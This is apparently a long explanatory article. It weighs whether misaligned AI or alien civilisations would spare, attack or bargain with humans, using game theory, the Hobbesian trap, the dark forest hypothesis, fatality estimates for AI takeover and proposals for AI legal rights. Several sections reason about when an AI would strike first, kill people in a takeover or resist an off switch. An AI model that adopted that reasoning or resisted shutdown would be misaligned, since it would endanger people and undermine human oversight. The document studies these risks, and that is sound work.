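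Christiano gives two reasons why AIs might be kind enough to spend a trillionth of their resources on humans. Minds shaped by training or evolution tend to have many untidy preferences, and the more they have, the more likely it is that at least one is slightly kind. Selection also does almost nothing to remove a preference that uses so small a share of an agent's resources.

Humans are only one example, so Christiano might be generalizing from a human quirk, like someone who predicts that AIs will like ice cream because humans do. He answers that any species about to build a powerful machine would wonder whether the machine would be kind, so people aren't asking the question just because they happen to be kind. He thinks this example should count for a good deal when the other evidence consists of guesses about what minds are like.

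Yudkowsky traces human kindness to a long list of accidents. For example, people had to trade favours, and they understand others by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano thinks the length of the list suggests that kindness can arise in many ways, and he points out that AIs learn from human writing and get rewarded for treating people well. He is more impressed by Yudkowsky's point that evolution shaped humans mostly before they were clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. This continued training might remove whatever kindness the AI had, but Christiano thinks that would happen only if kindness lowered its scores in training.

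Soares's main reply is that most of the many ways to care about what weak agents want would not be good for humans. An AI might grant people's wishes literally, and only the most careful people would survive that. It might also spend its small budget on something similar that it liked better. He says he might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship, which the fish might not regard as help. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues similarly that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice.

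Christiano answered that someone who wants to help a creature, and sees that it hates the proposed help, will normally try something else and can always leave it alone. Soares still doubted that an AI would care in this sensible way. But he said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans and change them into something it preferred, instead of killing them. He still expected a terrible outcome, but was a little less sure that it would be extinction.

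Neither of them can settle the matter by pointing to human conduct. People can care how a creature is treated without wanting its kind to continue. One participant in the discussion loathed factory farming and would spend a large part of his own money to end it, but would not mind a future with no chickens.

### A share or a fixed amount?

Christiano's argument also depends on how much of its resources an agent would spend on something it cares about only slightly. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a critic argued that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. If peaches and apples cost the same, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, not one apple for every hundred peaches.

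A reader's comment on Greenblatt's notes describes a hypothetical AI that counts every person it kills as a loss of 1 and every star it can use for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000. For this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars, so it would leave the Sun alone to keep everyone alive.

However, the AI would not wait a month. A month's delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies, but that is still about a third of a galaxy, or around 30 billion stars if each galaxy has 100 billion. To accept the delay, the AI would have to value each person at about four stars, 4,000 times as much as it does.

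Greenblatt replies that he means the other kind of caring, in which an agent will set aside a billionth of its resources however rich it is. He says people often care in a similar way, since few would kill an alien population to gain one more galaxy. His critics think this is a human habit that a superintelligence would probably lack. An AI that cares only about how much of something the universe ends up containing would behave like the one in the example, but an AI that also has rules or attachments concerning the people it has already met might not. The answer therefore depends on what kind of goals training produces.

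### Tiny preferences against humans

Another participant in the discussion of Soares's post asked why an AI that devotes a trillionth of its concern to protecting weak agents couldn't devote another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering, or to exercising arbitrary power over others. Both are vaguely human preferences, and an AI could pick up either from human writing.

Suppose an agent gives weight *k* to human survival and weight *h* to something incompatible with it, and would lose *c* by sparing people, all measured as shares of everything the agent could get. It spares them if *k* − *h* is greater than *c*. If *k* and *h* are both zero, the agent won't spare people if it would lose anything by doing so. But if *c* is a billionth and *k* is a millionth, people survive unless *h* is also close to a millionth or larger. The less the agent would lose by sparing people, the more the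 outcome depends on very small preferences in either direction.

An AI could prefer human extinction without being cruel. Greenblatt's critic suggested that an AI might want to make Earth beautiful, save its ecosystems or fill it with more intelligent life, and that any of these could involve removing the current inhabitants. Greenblatt replied that an AI could usually do what it liked with Earth and use few resources to keep the humans alive somewhere else. That reply works for preferences about the planet but not for preferences about the people, because an AI that wanted happier or more grateful humans might alter the existing ones beyond recognition.

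Christiano argues only that an AI is unlikely to be completely indifferent to humans, and he accepts that its preferences could easily conflict with theirs. If he is right, an AI is less likely to kill people merely because they are in the way, but it may still target them, so his argument supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. The participant who raised this problem also worried that survival under such an AI could be worse than death, in which case a lower chance of extinction would not be very reassuring.

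### How many people would die?

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction, and about 50% of people would die on average. He defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power on Earth, excluding cases where they do so through deals with humans that they then largely keep. He counts it as death if an AI changes someone so drastically against their will that they become a very different person, but not if a person agrees to continue as a software copy.

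His estimate for industrial expansion starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small reason to keep humans alive. They might care slightly about humans, or another powerful party, such as an alien civilisation, might reward them for it. He then allows a 20% chance that a small reason isn't enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept a delay, might be racing one another, or might never get round to it, just as human organisations rarely get round to minor goals unrelated to their main work. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a small reason exists and is enough. He raises this a little because the AIs might care a lot about humans or might not want to expand quickly.

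| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| A motive to kill people or do something as bad | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No separate figure; about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die on average. That adds roughly another 25%, so the expected share of people who die is about 50%.

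The last row covers deaths that help AIs gain or keep power, including deaths in failed attempts. Greenblatt thinks almost nobody or most people could die this way. He expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker, because they would find it harder to win without killing. Some critics think a takeover would nearly always involve mass killing, since an AI doesn't need subjects to rule. Greenblatt replies that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that if an AI is steadily gaining power, killing people early may just provoke resistance.

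People could also lose control of their future without mass death. Takeover by definition means they have lost it, even in the 75% of takeover cases in which Greenblatt estimates humanity would survive. The survivors might live much as before, or in shelters on a planet whose oceans had boiled away. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a milder possibility, in which a superintelligence reshapes the world but lets weaker minds keep some autonomy because they were already there. People would run their own lives but have little say in anything larger.

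Greenblatt calls his post low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and his numbers are judgements rather than measurements. In a later, more pessimistic comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people to about 35% and put the chance of effective extinction at about 25%. He gave only about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough of their own accord to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. Possible deals with other powers accounted for roughly 60% of his hope that AIs would have some reason to do so. An AI completely indifferent to humans could still accept such a deal, but people would be relying on outsiders nobody has ever met.

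Others expect much worse. One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted the basic argument but put the chance that AIs would have even a small reason to spare people at no more than 10–15%. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, says that the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction. This claim is broader than Greenblatt's because it includes the chance that a takeover happens. The two sides disagree less about what an indifferent superintelligence would do, since Greenblatt also thinks that AIs with effectively all power and no reason at all to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion.

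### When would indifference be harmless?

An indifferent agent can leave humans alone because it wants little or because it is far away. Yudkowsky's AI in the woods needs only a small solar panel, and a civilisation a thousand light-years away could use the entire output of its own star without harming anyone here. Humans are safe from such agents only as long as the agents' activity does not reach anything humans depend on. If the distant civilisation began sending out machines that turned every planetary system they reached into more machines, it could destroy Earth while remaining just as indifferent to humans.

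An AI built on Earth starts out where its activity is most likely to hurt people, and the nearest mines, factories and power stations are here too. This makes an indifferent AI more dangerous than an equally capable, equally indifferent civilisation elsewhere, at least early on, when moving its industry into space would take the longest.

Once an agent powerful enough to use a whole planet or star has begun to do so nearby, humans probably survive only if it has some reason to spare them. How strong that reason must be depends heavily on whether the agent has rivals. An agent that already controls everything loses less than a billionth of its resources by waiting a month for humans' sake. In a race against equals, it might lose half of what it could have had by waiting that long. A concern for humans that would easily have protected them in the first case would then be hundreds of millions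 of times too weak.

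## When would such an agent attack humans, and when would it bargain?

An agent that attacks humans on purpose, or bargains with them, has to consider what they might do, unlike one whose industry kills them as a side effect. Even an agent with nothing against humans might attack because it expects them to attack it, switch it off or keep something it wants. Humans can reason the same way about the agent, so either side could start a war that both would rather avoid.

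### The Hobbesian trap

Suppose you are lost in the woods and meet a stranger. You would both do best to look for the way out together, but the stranger might knock you out and take your things, so perhaps you should strike first. *Place Your Bets* (Koberlein, 2023) uses this example to explain the Hobbesian trap, in which two sides that would both prefer peace attack because each fears that the other will.

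A small game shows how this happens. Humans and an agent each decide whether to wait or strike, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to humans, and the second is its value to the agent.

| | Agent waits | Agent strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Humans wait | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| Humans strike | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. If humans were sure the agent would wait, they would wait too, since waiting would get them 10 and striking only 8. If they were sure it would strike, they would also strike, since that would get them 3 and waiting would get them 0. The agent is in the same position, so both peace and war are stable once each side expects them.

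Suppose humans think the agent will strike with probability *q*. Waiting is worth 10(1 − *q*) to them, and striking is worth 8(1 − *q*) + 3*q*, so waiting is better only if *q* is below 40%. Humans who think there is a 45% chance that the agent will strike will therefore strike, even though they want peace and think the agent probably does too.

Fear of the other side's fear can push them over this limit. Suppose humans think there is a 30% chance that the agent is a predator that will attack whatever they do, which is not enough on its own to make them attack. But they also think that a peaceful agent has a 20% chance of misjudging them and attacking out of fear. The total chance of attack is then 30% + 70% × 20% = 44%, so they attack first. An agent that can follow this reasoning has more reason to fear humans.

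The limit depends on four values. Call the value of peace *a*, of striking an opponent that waits *b*, of waiting while the opponent strikes *c*, and of both striking *d*. If peace is worth more than a successful attack, waiting is better when

*q* < (*a* − *b*) / [(*a* − *b*) + (*d* − *c*)]

Here *a* − *b* is what a side loses by attacking a peaceful opponent, and *d* − *c* is what it saves by attacking a hostile one instead of waiting. The next table changes the other payoffs for both sides, keeping *a* at 10 and *c* at 0.

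| Situation | *b* | *d* | Waiting is better if the chance of attack is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game above | 8 | 3 | 40% |
| A first strike costs the attacker almost nothing | 9.5 | 3 | 14% |
| Each side can hit back hard after any strike | 2 | 1 | 89% |
| Conquest is worth more than peace | 12 | 3 | Never |

The power to retaliate protects both sides even if neither trusts the other much. The last row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking whether the other attacks or waits, so trust does not help, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

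Whether each side attacks or bargains depends on what it believes about these values. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the fear that AI could find and destroy a country's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers. Some analysts think countermeasures would prevent this, but even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

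### The dark forest

In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, every civilisation is like an armed hunter creeping through the trees who shoots any other living thing he finds. The dark forest hypothesis is that real civilisations also destroy any others they detect. This would explain why nobody has detected aliens, since the survivors would be keeping quiet.

Liu's characters start from the premises that survival is a civilisation's first need, and that civilisations keep expanding while the amount of matter stays the same. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, describes two more premises. One is the suspicion chain, in which no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, partly because they are too far apart to talk properly. The other is the technology explosion, the possibility that a civilisation that is harmless today will suddenly overtake its neighbours,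 which makes sparing a weak one risky.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, use the philosophy of language to argue that the suspicion chain should be taken seriously. On an influential view, words get their meaning from how speakers use them in context. Quine's linguist can at least watch the local man and see the rabbit, but a radio message from another star arrives without context, and a reply takes years. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that exchanging signals cannot produce meaningful communication. Fear could then lead both sides to make the risk-dominant choice, which is the one that does better on average against an opponent equally likely to wait or strike. In the first game above, that choice is to strike, which averages 5.5, while waiting averages 5.

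Naudé goes further and argues that an alien civilisation that detected Earth would do best to strike, regardless of what humans intended. He uses game trees, diagrams in which the players move in turn. In his trees, attacking does the attacker no harm, and a successful strike gives it a gain by removing a future threat, while peace is worth zero to both sides. His conclusion follows almost entirely from these values. Naudé mentions that a strike might reveal the attacker's position, but he does not include this risk in the trees.

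Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, objects that civilisations can't easily hide from each other. Little between the stars blocks the view, and humans already observe planets around other stars. A far more advanced civilisation could build much better telescopes or send probes. If such civilisations wanted to destroy all others, they could check every star, and they would probably have destroyed humans already. If they are all too afraid to build anything visible, it is unclear who would destroy the others. Smith finds it reasonable to fear that a few civilisations are murderous, but he says this doesn't make it rational to become one of them.

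The objection is strongest against hunters that destroy every living planet because, as *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* points out, Earth's atmosphere has shown chemical signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. It is weaker against hunters that wait for signs of technology, because radio broadcasts have been leaving Earth for only about a century. No civilisation more than about 50 light years away could have detected them and attacked by now, even with a weapon travelling at the speed of light.

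Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that the existence of other civilisations could deter two neighbours from attacking each other. If humans found a civilisation nearby, this would suggest that many more exist unseen, since two neighbours would be an odd coincidence in an almost empty galaxy. The game would then have more than two players, and some mechanism might stop civilisations from attacking. If each side assumed that the other was unlikely to attack, neither would be driven to strike first out of fear.

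One such mechanism could be fear of witnesses. Suppose that anyone who strikes has a 20% chance of being destroyed by an unseen third party. In the first game, the value of striking a peaceful opponent falls from 8 to 6.4, and the value of both striking falls from 3 to 2.4. Waiting is then better as long as the opponent's chance of attacking is below 60%, up from 40%. This effect doesn't require a real third party, as long as both sides think there might be one.

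The unseen witnesses might destroy an attacker because it had shown itself to be dangerous, even if they cared nothing for the victim. Liu's premises therefore seem to support hiding more than attacking, because an attack would reveal the attacker's location to every other civilisation. But a civilisation might be able to attack without revealing itself. Naudé suggests that it could broadcast malicious computer code, or instructions for a device that turned out to be a bomb.

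Koberlein also describes a more hopeful argument by Steven Firth, who thinks both sides should pay more attention to the benefits of contact. Firth argues that a civilisation with advanced technology must have learned to cooperate, and that both sides could gain a lot by exchanging information. If peace were worth 20 instead of 10 in the first game, waiting would be better as long as the chance of attack was below 80%. This only helps if the aliens also see those benefits and are willing to cooperate with outsiders.

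### How far does this apply to AI?

Most conflicts of interest do not end in war, because war destroys things that both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a standard model of this to humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. Two sides want shares of the same resources. War would destroy a fraction *d* of them, and the winner would take the rest. If the first side wins with probability *p*, it expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and the other expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). If they are evenly matched and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each expects 40%, so any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40% is better for both than war.

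Goldstein nevertheless sees a significant risk of war, because the usual obstacles to a bargain would be especially large. One is disagreement about who would win. If each side puts its own chances at 70%, each expects 56% from fighting, and no division can give both that much. Humans can't learn much about how an AI would do in a war from its score on a multiple-choice test, and they have no earlier wars with AIs to learn from. Some humans might also refuse to believe that an AI could be a real opponent, and so see no need to bargain.

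AI capabilities may also grow quickly, which would make a lasting bargain hard to reach. Suppose humans would have an 80% chance of winning a war now but only 30% in five years. If war destroys 20% of the resources, humans can expect to get 64% of the original total by fighting now, and the AI can expect 16%. Both would prefer a permanent division that gives humans 70% and the AI 30%. But in five years the AI could expect 56% from fighting, so it would have no reason to keep accepting 30%. Humans who foresee this may attack while they are ahead, and an AI that expects them to attack may strike first. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that preventive wars like this and pre-emptive attacks share a common mechanism.

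Some concessions would change the balance of power. Humans may want an AI to accept an off switch, but an AI that accepts one gives up much of its ability to make humans keep their side of the deal. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground such as the Golan Heights, where whichever side gets the territory also gets a military advantage.

A war between humans and AIs could also be hard to limit. Human enemies often observe limits without negotiating them, such as not crossing a shoreline or not using nuclear weapons. These limits are easier to keep when both sides have similar things to protect, like their own cities and civilians. AIs might have neither, and their data centres might be inside human cities.

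Suspicion may be easier to reduce with an AI than with the hunters in the forest, because people can test and study the AI. The AI can't examine humans in the same way, but it can read a lot about how they have behaved.

Goldstein's model does not apply to an AI vastly stronger than humans, which would risk almost nothing by attacking. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* suggests that unseen civilisations could restrain even a misaligned superintelligence, because it could not be sure who was watching. *Game Theory Effect of Potential Alien Civilizations on AI* concedes that such arguments fail for an AI that does not consider its own survival, such as a paperclip maximiser. But if Bostrom is right about instrumental goals, a paperclip maximiser would want to survive to make more paperclips. A better example would be an AI that wanted to finish one quick task and did not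 care what happened afterwards.

### Would a powerful agent trade with humans?

Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could do many things people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, finding leaks and keeping other insects off crops, so humans must have some other reason for not trading with them. Grace is responding to a common argument that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with humans instead of killing them, because humans don't trade with ants. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

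People can't force ants to work for them, and they can't hire ants either, because there is no way to tell ants what the job is or that it comes with a reward. Even a simple deal would help both sides. If ants could understand that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey, people would not need to poison them. Grace concludes that the lack of communication, rather than the ants' weakness, prevents trade, and an AI can communicate with humans.

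But ants can do things that humans can't, and a strong enough AI might do everything humans do. Grace accepts that humans would at some point be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us, though she thinks this might happen long after AIs become very powerful.

Both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her tax return in half an hour, while her accountant Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns. An AI that wanted to find prime numbers might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers, so it could use all its chips to look for primes.

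Bargaining works only if supporting the humans takes little of whatever the AI is short of. Humans don't need computer chips to live, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to take the world's power supply and let humans starve. The AI might also build robots that could maintain the servers using fewer resources than it takes to feed a person. Similarly, horses could still pull things after tractors arrived, but they were no longer worth feeding for most farm work.

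Humans could also bargain with their ability to cause damage. Suppose an AI has a 99.9% chance of winning a war that would destroy 0.1% of all resources. If it fights, it can expect to end up with about 99.8% of the resources, so it should be willing to give humans up to 0.2% to avoid the war. If the resources included the Sun's output, that share would be about a trillion times the energy that eight billion human bodies use. The AI would have a reason to keep giving humans this share only as long as they could still do that much damage.

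### How could either side make a promise that the other believes?

A commitment is credible if the other side has good reason to think that whoever made it will keep it. A promise alone is rarely enough, because an agent that plans to break it can make the same promise as one that plans to keep it. The promise is more credible if breaking it would be impossible or would leave the agent worse off, or if the other side can see that the agent wants to keep it.

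Bostrom suggests that an agent could win trust by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and making its goals visible to others. Humans can rarely do this, because nobody can inspect a person's mind to check whether a promise is sincere. In the power-shift example, the humans would lose their reason to attack if the AI could prove it would never ask for more than 30%.

For this to work, humans would have to understand what they were being shown, but nobody can currently read an AI system's goals directly from its construction. The AI would also have to show that it couldn't change its goals back after the inspection, and that it had no copies with different goals. An alien civilisation could describe its goals in a message, but humans would have no way to check the description. Visible goals don't always lead to peace either, because humans who could see that an AI wanted to remove them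 would have a stronger reason to attack it.

An AI would also need a reason to trust humans, who can't make their goals visible and whose governments change. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might one day help countries make binding commitments. People already rely on courts to enforce many of their promises to each other, and Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs access to courts too.

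### Could legal rights for AI make peace pay?

AI systems are currently property. If an AI turns out to be partly misaligned, its owner will usually want to switch it off and replace it with one that does more of what the owner wants. The owner gets the benefit, but everyone bears the risk that the AI fights back. Threatening the AI with legal punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to shut it down.

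Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. They argue that a right not to be deleted would not reliably change these incentives. Such a right would burden humans and benefit them little, so an AI would have reason to doubt that they would keep respecting it.

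They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. A single contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small exchanges, which make both sides better off. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth more than the 5,000 a side could get by attacking.

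There is some evidence from studies of humans that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings may not apply to agents that, unlike humans, can copy themselves or become a thousand times more capable in a few years.

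The calculation depends heavily on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein say that if later exchanges counted for less, this would generally just mean that more were needed. That is true only if their value falls very slowly. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less to an AI than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, so attacking is still the better choice. For trade to be better in this example, the value must fall by less than 0.06% each time. The figures are only illustrative, but an AI that expects to replace human labour soon may care very little about its later exchanges with humans. The argument also requires that nobody knows when trade will end, because otherwise each side would have a reason to attack just before the last exchange.

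Even if peace is worth more than attacking, each side has to expect the other to keep it. With Salib and Goldstein's figures for war, if peace is worth 6,000 to each side, waiting is better only if the chance that the other side attacks is below 50%. If peace is worth 20,000, the limit rises to 94%. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help with this too, by showing AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

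The most serious objection to giving AIs rights is that an AI could use its property to become so powerful that it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights a moderately powerful AI would attack anyway, so in the worst case rights delay the war. They accept that humans might have won the earlier war and would lose the later one. They would not give AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or have full privacy, and would make the other rights conditional on AIs not building up the means to harm humans.

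Their reply depends on the assumption that AIs without rights would attack. But like Carlsmith's employee, an AI might behave well because it was fairly content or disliked what it would have to do to attack. Letting such an AI accumulate wealth could increase the danger. The case for rights is therefore strongest for an AI that would otherwise attack, might lose, and still wants something from humans.

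### Which outcome is most likely?

The table assumes that the agent wants something humans affect and that it acts fairly rationally.

| Circumstances | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| The agent needs humans and would probably lose a war | It cooperates or bargains, whatever its final goal |
| Either side might win, striking first is a large advantage, and neither can check the other's intentions | Either side may attack out of fear |
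| One side is quickly becoming stronger and cannot bind itself | The side that is falling behind may attack early |
| Both sides can retaliate, or both fear third parties | Each leaves the other alone, even without trust |
| Both sides gain from trade, can enforce their deals and expect trade to continue | They trade, provided each expects the other to |
| The agent would win at almost no cost and gains nothing from humans alive | It takes what it wants unless its own goals give it a reason not to |

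An AI could move through several of these situations as it became more capable. Early on, it would need humans to make its chips and supply its power, so it would have good reason to bargain. The risk of an attack out of fear would be greatest later, when the AI could survive without humans but might still lose a war against them. Humans would be as likely as the AI to start that war, because they would know their chances were getting worse. If the AI then became strong enough to win easily, earlier agreements would protect humans only as long as it still wanted to keep them.

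## How good a model is a stranger in a city?

People in cities rarely fall into the Hobbesian trap. A commuter may pass thousands of people in a day without knowing what any of them want, and almost none of them will ever attack her. One could argue from this that unknown motives alone are no reason to expect hostility from an alien or an AI.

Crime figures suggest that a stranger passed in a city is very unlikely to be a killer. According to United Nations figures quoted by Human Progress, the global homicide rate fell from 5.9 victims per 100,000 people in 2015 to 5.1 in 2024. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime bases its global estimates on national data (*Intentional Homicide*, 2026). If a woman at average risk passes 1,000 strangers a day, the chance that a particular passer-by would kill her is about one in seven billion, even assuming that strangers commit every homicide.

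But harmless motives can't be the whole explanation. If every victim has a different killer, about one person in 20,000 kills somebody in a given year. Someone who passes 1,000 different people a day passes one of that year's killers roughly every three weeks, but nearly always gets home safely. Many killings arise from particular conflicts. Global Issues' *Homicide a bigger killer than armed conflict and terrorism combined* (2023) attributes 22% of homicides worldwide, and half of those in the Americas, to organised crime. It also gives a homicide rate of 15 per 100,000 for the Americas in 2021, while the rates in Asia, Europe and Oceania were far below the world average of 5.8. People on these continents hardly differ in their basic nature, so most of the gap must come from circumstances.

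In the science fiction novel *The Killing Star*, Pellegrino uses strangers in a city to argue for fear. He asks the reader to imagine walking through Central Park in New York late at night. Friendly and dangerous people dress alike and hide their weapons, so the safest plan is to keep quiet until morning. He considers the universe worse because it has no policeman and no way out, and the night never ends. The people in the park at midnight may be the same people who were on the pavement at noon. Whether the comparison is reassuring depends on how many of the conditions that make strangers safe by day would also apply to an alien or an AI.

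### What keeps strangers peaceful?

The economist Paul Seabright, in *The Company of Strangers*, describes early humans as a "shy, murderous ape" that lived in bands of close relatives and fought or fled from strangers. People began to settle down only about ten thousand years ago, too recently for their genes to have changed much. If you gathered one of your ancestors from each generation since then, they would fit in a medium-sized lecture hall. Seabright thinks the earliest of them would almost certainly be more like you biologically than the stranger sitting next to you on a train.

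Human nature alone can't explain why cities are safe, because people had much the same nature when they were fighting strangers. Seabright mostly credits institutions, meaning rules of behaviour, many of them informal, that lead people to treat strangers as "honorary friends".

Shared human nature still helps, because it makes such rules easier to learn. The sociologist Erving Goffman described a habit he called civil inattention, in which people who pass each other glance briefly and then look away. The glance acknowledges the other person, and looking away shows that they are neither hostile nor afraid. An alien might not know this convention, while an AI trained on human writing would know it but could follow it whatever its motives.

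A review of Seabright's book in American Scientist (2005) compares people in a crowd to a cab horse in Cairo, which needs blinkers to get through the traffic without shying. People seem able to shut out the strangers around them in a similar way and get on with their business. If so, they are calm mostly out of habit and have not judged anyone's motives, so their calm is poor evidence about how safe they would be with a new kind of agent.

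Strangers in a city also have roughly equal power. A man with a knife can kill one or perhaps several passers-by, but he can't defeat everyone else in the street. Visitors from another star would probably be too strong for humans to stop. Current AI systems are closer to the man with the knife, because people can still switch them off.

Laws work largely because a criminal is weaker than the society that enforces them. The economist Robin Hanson expects legal and social incentives to restrain AIs much as they restrain humans, and expects people to design AIs to fit into roughly human roles. In an essay on Hanson's views, Carlsmith replies that Hanson too readily assumes these incentives will still protect humans if AIs hold most of the hard power. An AI might still obey the law because it cared about it, but then the protection would depend on the AI's motives, which are unknown.

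Reputation has a similar limit. A shopkeeper who cheats a stranger may lose customers, and an AI model that harms its users may lose them to a competitor, or its developer may retrain it. An alien civilisation that destroyed Earth would have no reputation to protect unless others were watching.

Seabright particularly emphasises mutual dependence. In cities, most of the people who supply a resident's food, clothing and medicine are strangers, and he knows of no other species whose unrelated members depend on each other in such complex ways. Current AI systems depend on people in a comparable way, but a civilisation that has never traded with humans needs nothing from them.

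These protections apply mainly to members of the same society. In *Aliens*, Peter Turchin, who studies how societies evolve, accepts that the chance of being killed by another person has fallen at least tenfold over the last few thousand years. He thinks this happened mainly because people learned to cooperate in larger groups, which suppressed violence within each group. Outsiders did not benefit in the same way. Atrocities and genocide have been much more likely in wars between culturally dissimilar peoples, because people find it easier to treat a very different enemy as less than human. An alien would not even need to make that adjustment. Today's low homicide rate is therefore a good guide to how people treat members of their own society, but not to how they treat outsiders.

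Another weakness is that homicide figures count only deliberate violence. Seabright notes that cities have also produced pollution and disease on an unprecedented scale, and that they use up the surrounding land's resources and send their waste there. Residents can do this without wishing harm to anyone outside the city. An indifferent agent might treat humans less like fellow residents than like whatever lived on the land around the city.

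### One hostile agent in a thousand

Many unknown agents together may pose a high risk even if each one is very unlikely to be dangerous. Suppose there are 1,000 agents with independent motives, and each has a 0.1% chance of being gravely hostile. The chance that at least one is hostile is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agents are instead copies with identical motives, either all of them are hostile or none is, and the chance stays at 0.1%.

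There are also cases in between, such as ten different AI models with 100 copies of each.

| Different models | Copies of each | Chance that at least one agent is hostile | Average number of hostile agents, if there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |

Every row of the table has the same expected number of hostile agents, which is one. With more copying, hostility becomes less likely but more widespread if it occurs. People in a city are near the bottom of the table because each has their own history and quarrels. AI systems are nearer the top because companies run huge numbers of copies of a few models. Copies can still behave differently when given different tasks, but a situation that leads one copy to do harm will probably have the same effect on others.

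Separately trained models may not be independent either, as the similar results for Mythos 5 and other companies' models suggest. A low estimate for each model may reflect a doubt that applies to all of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the usual way of training AI makes one model in ten hostile, and a 99% chance that it makes none hostile. Any given model then has a 0.1% chance of being hostile, as before. But among 1,000 separately trained models, the chance of at least one hostile model is only 1%, and if there are any, there will be about 100. This doubt hardly arises with human strangers, because police and health authorities have long counted homicides. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent machines, so the 0.1% is only an illustration.

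Whether it is enough for nearly all agents to be harmless depends on how much damage a single hostile one can do. A city can withstand some murderers because each can do only limited damage before others intervene. If one in a thousand residents of a city of a million were a murderer and each murderer killed one person, 1,000 people would die and 99.9% of the population would survive. But if the city had 1,000 agents that could each kill everyone, nobody could stop them, and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a murderer, there would be a 63% chance that the whole population would die.

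This calculation leaves out the other 999 agents. If they were as powerful as the hostile one and wanted to protect humans, they could act as police, and humans might be safer with many independent agents than with one. If all 1,000 were copies of the hostile agent, there would be no other agents to protect humans from them.

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay about Hanson argued that intelligent people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as one group. The reader expects AIs to be divided in the same way, so that future conflicts would not simply set AIs against humans. Another reader answered that a takeover seems less likely if many of the AIs are reliably on humanity's side, but that otherwise the outcome might be much the same even if the AIs weren't united. The second reader seems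 right that division alone isn't enough to protect humans, because a fight between two AIs that cared nothing for humans could kill as many people as an alliance between them.

### Aliens, conquerors and neighbours in the wild

The blogger Dynomight prefers to compare advanced AI with very intelligent aliens. In *Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments* (2025), Dynomight argues that few people would say it would definitely be fine if aliens with an IQ of 300 came to Earth, and that everyone else should accept that an equally intelligent AI carries some risk. Dynomight told readers that the aim was to find the scenario that needs the fewest assumptions and is hardest to dispute. The scenario therefore leaves out AIs copying or improving themselves, which would make it more alarming but give sceptics more to reject.

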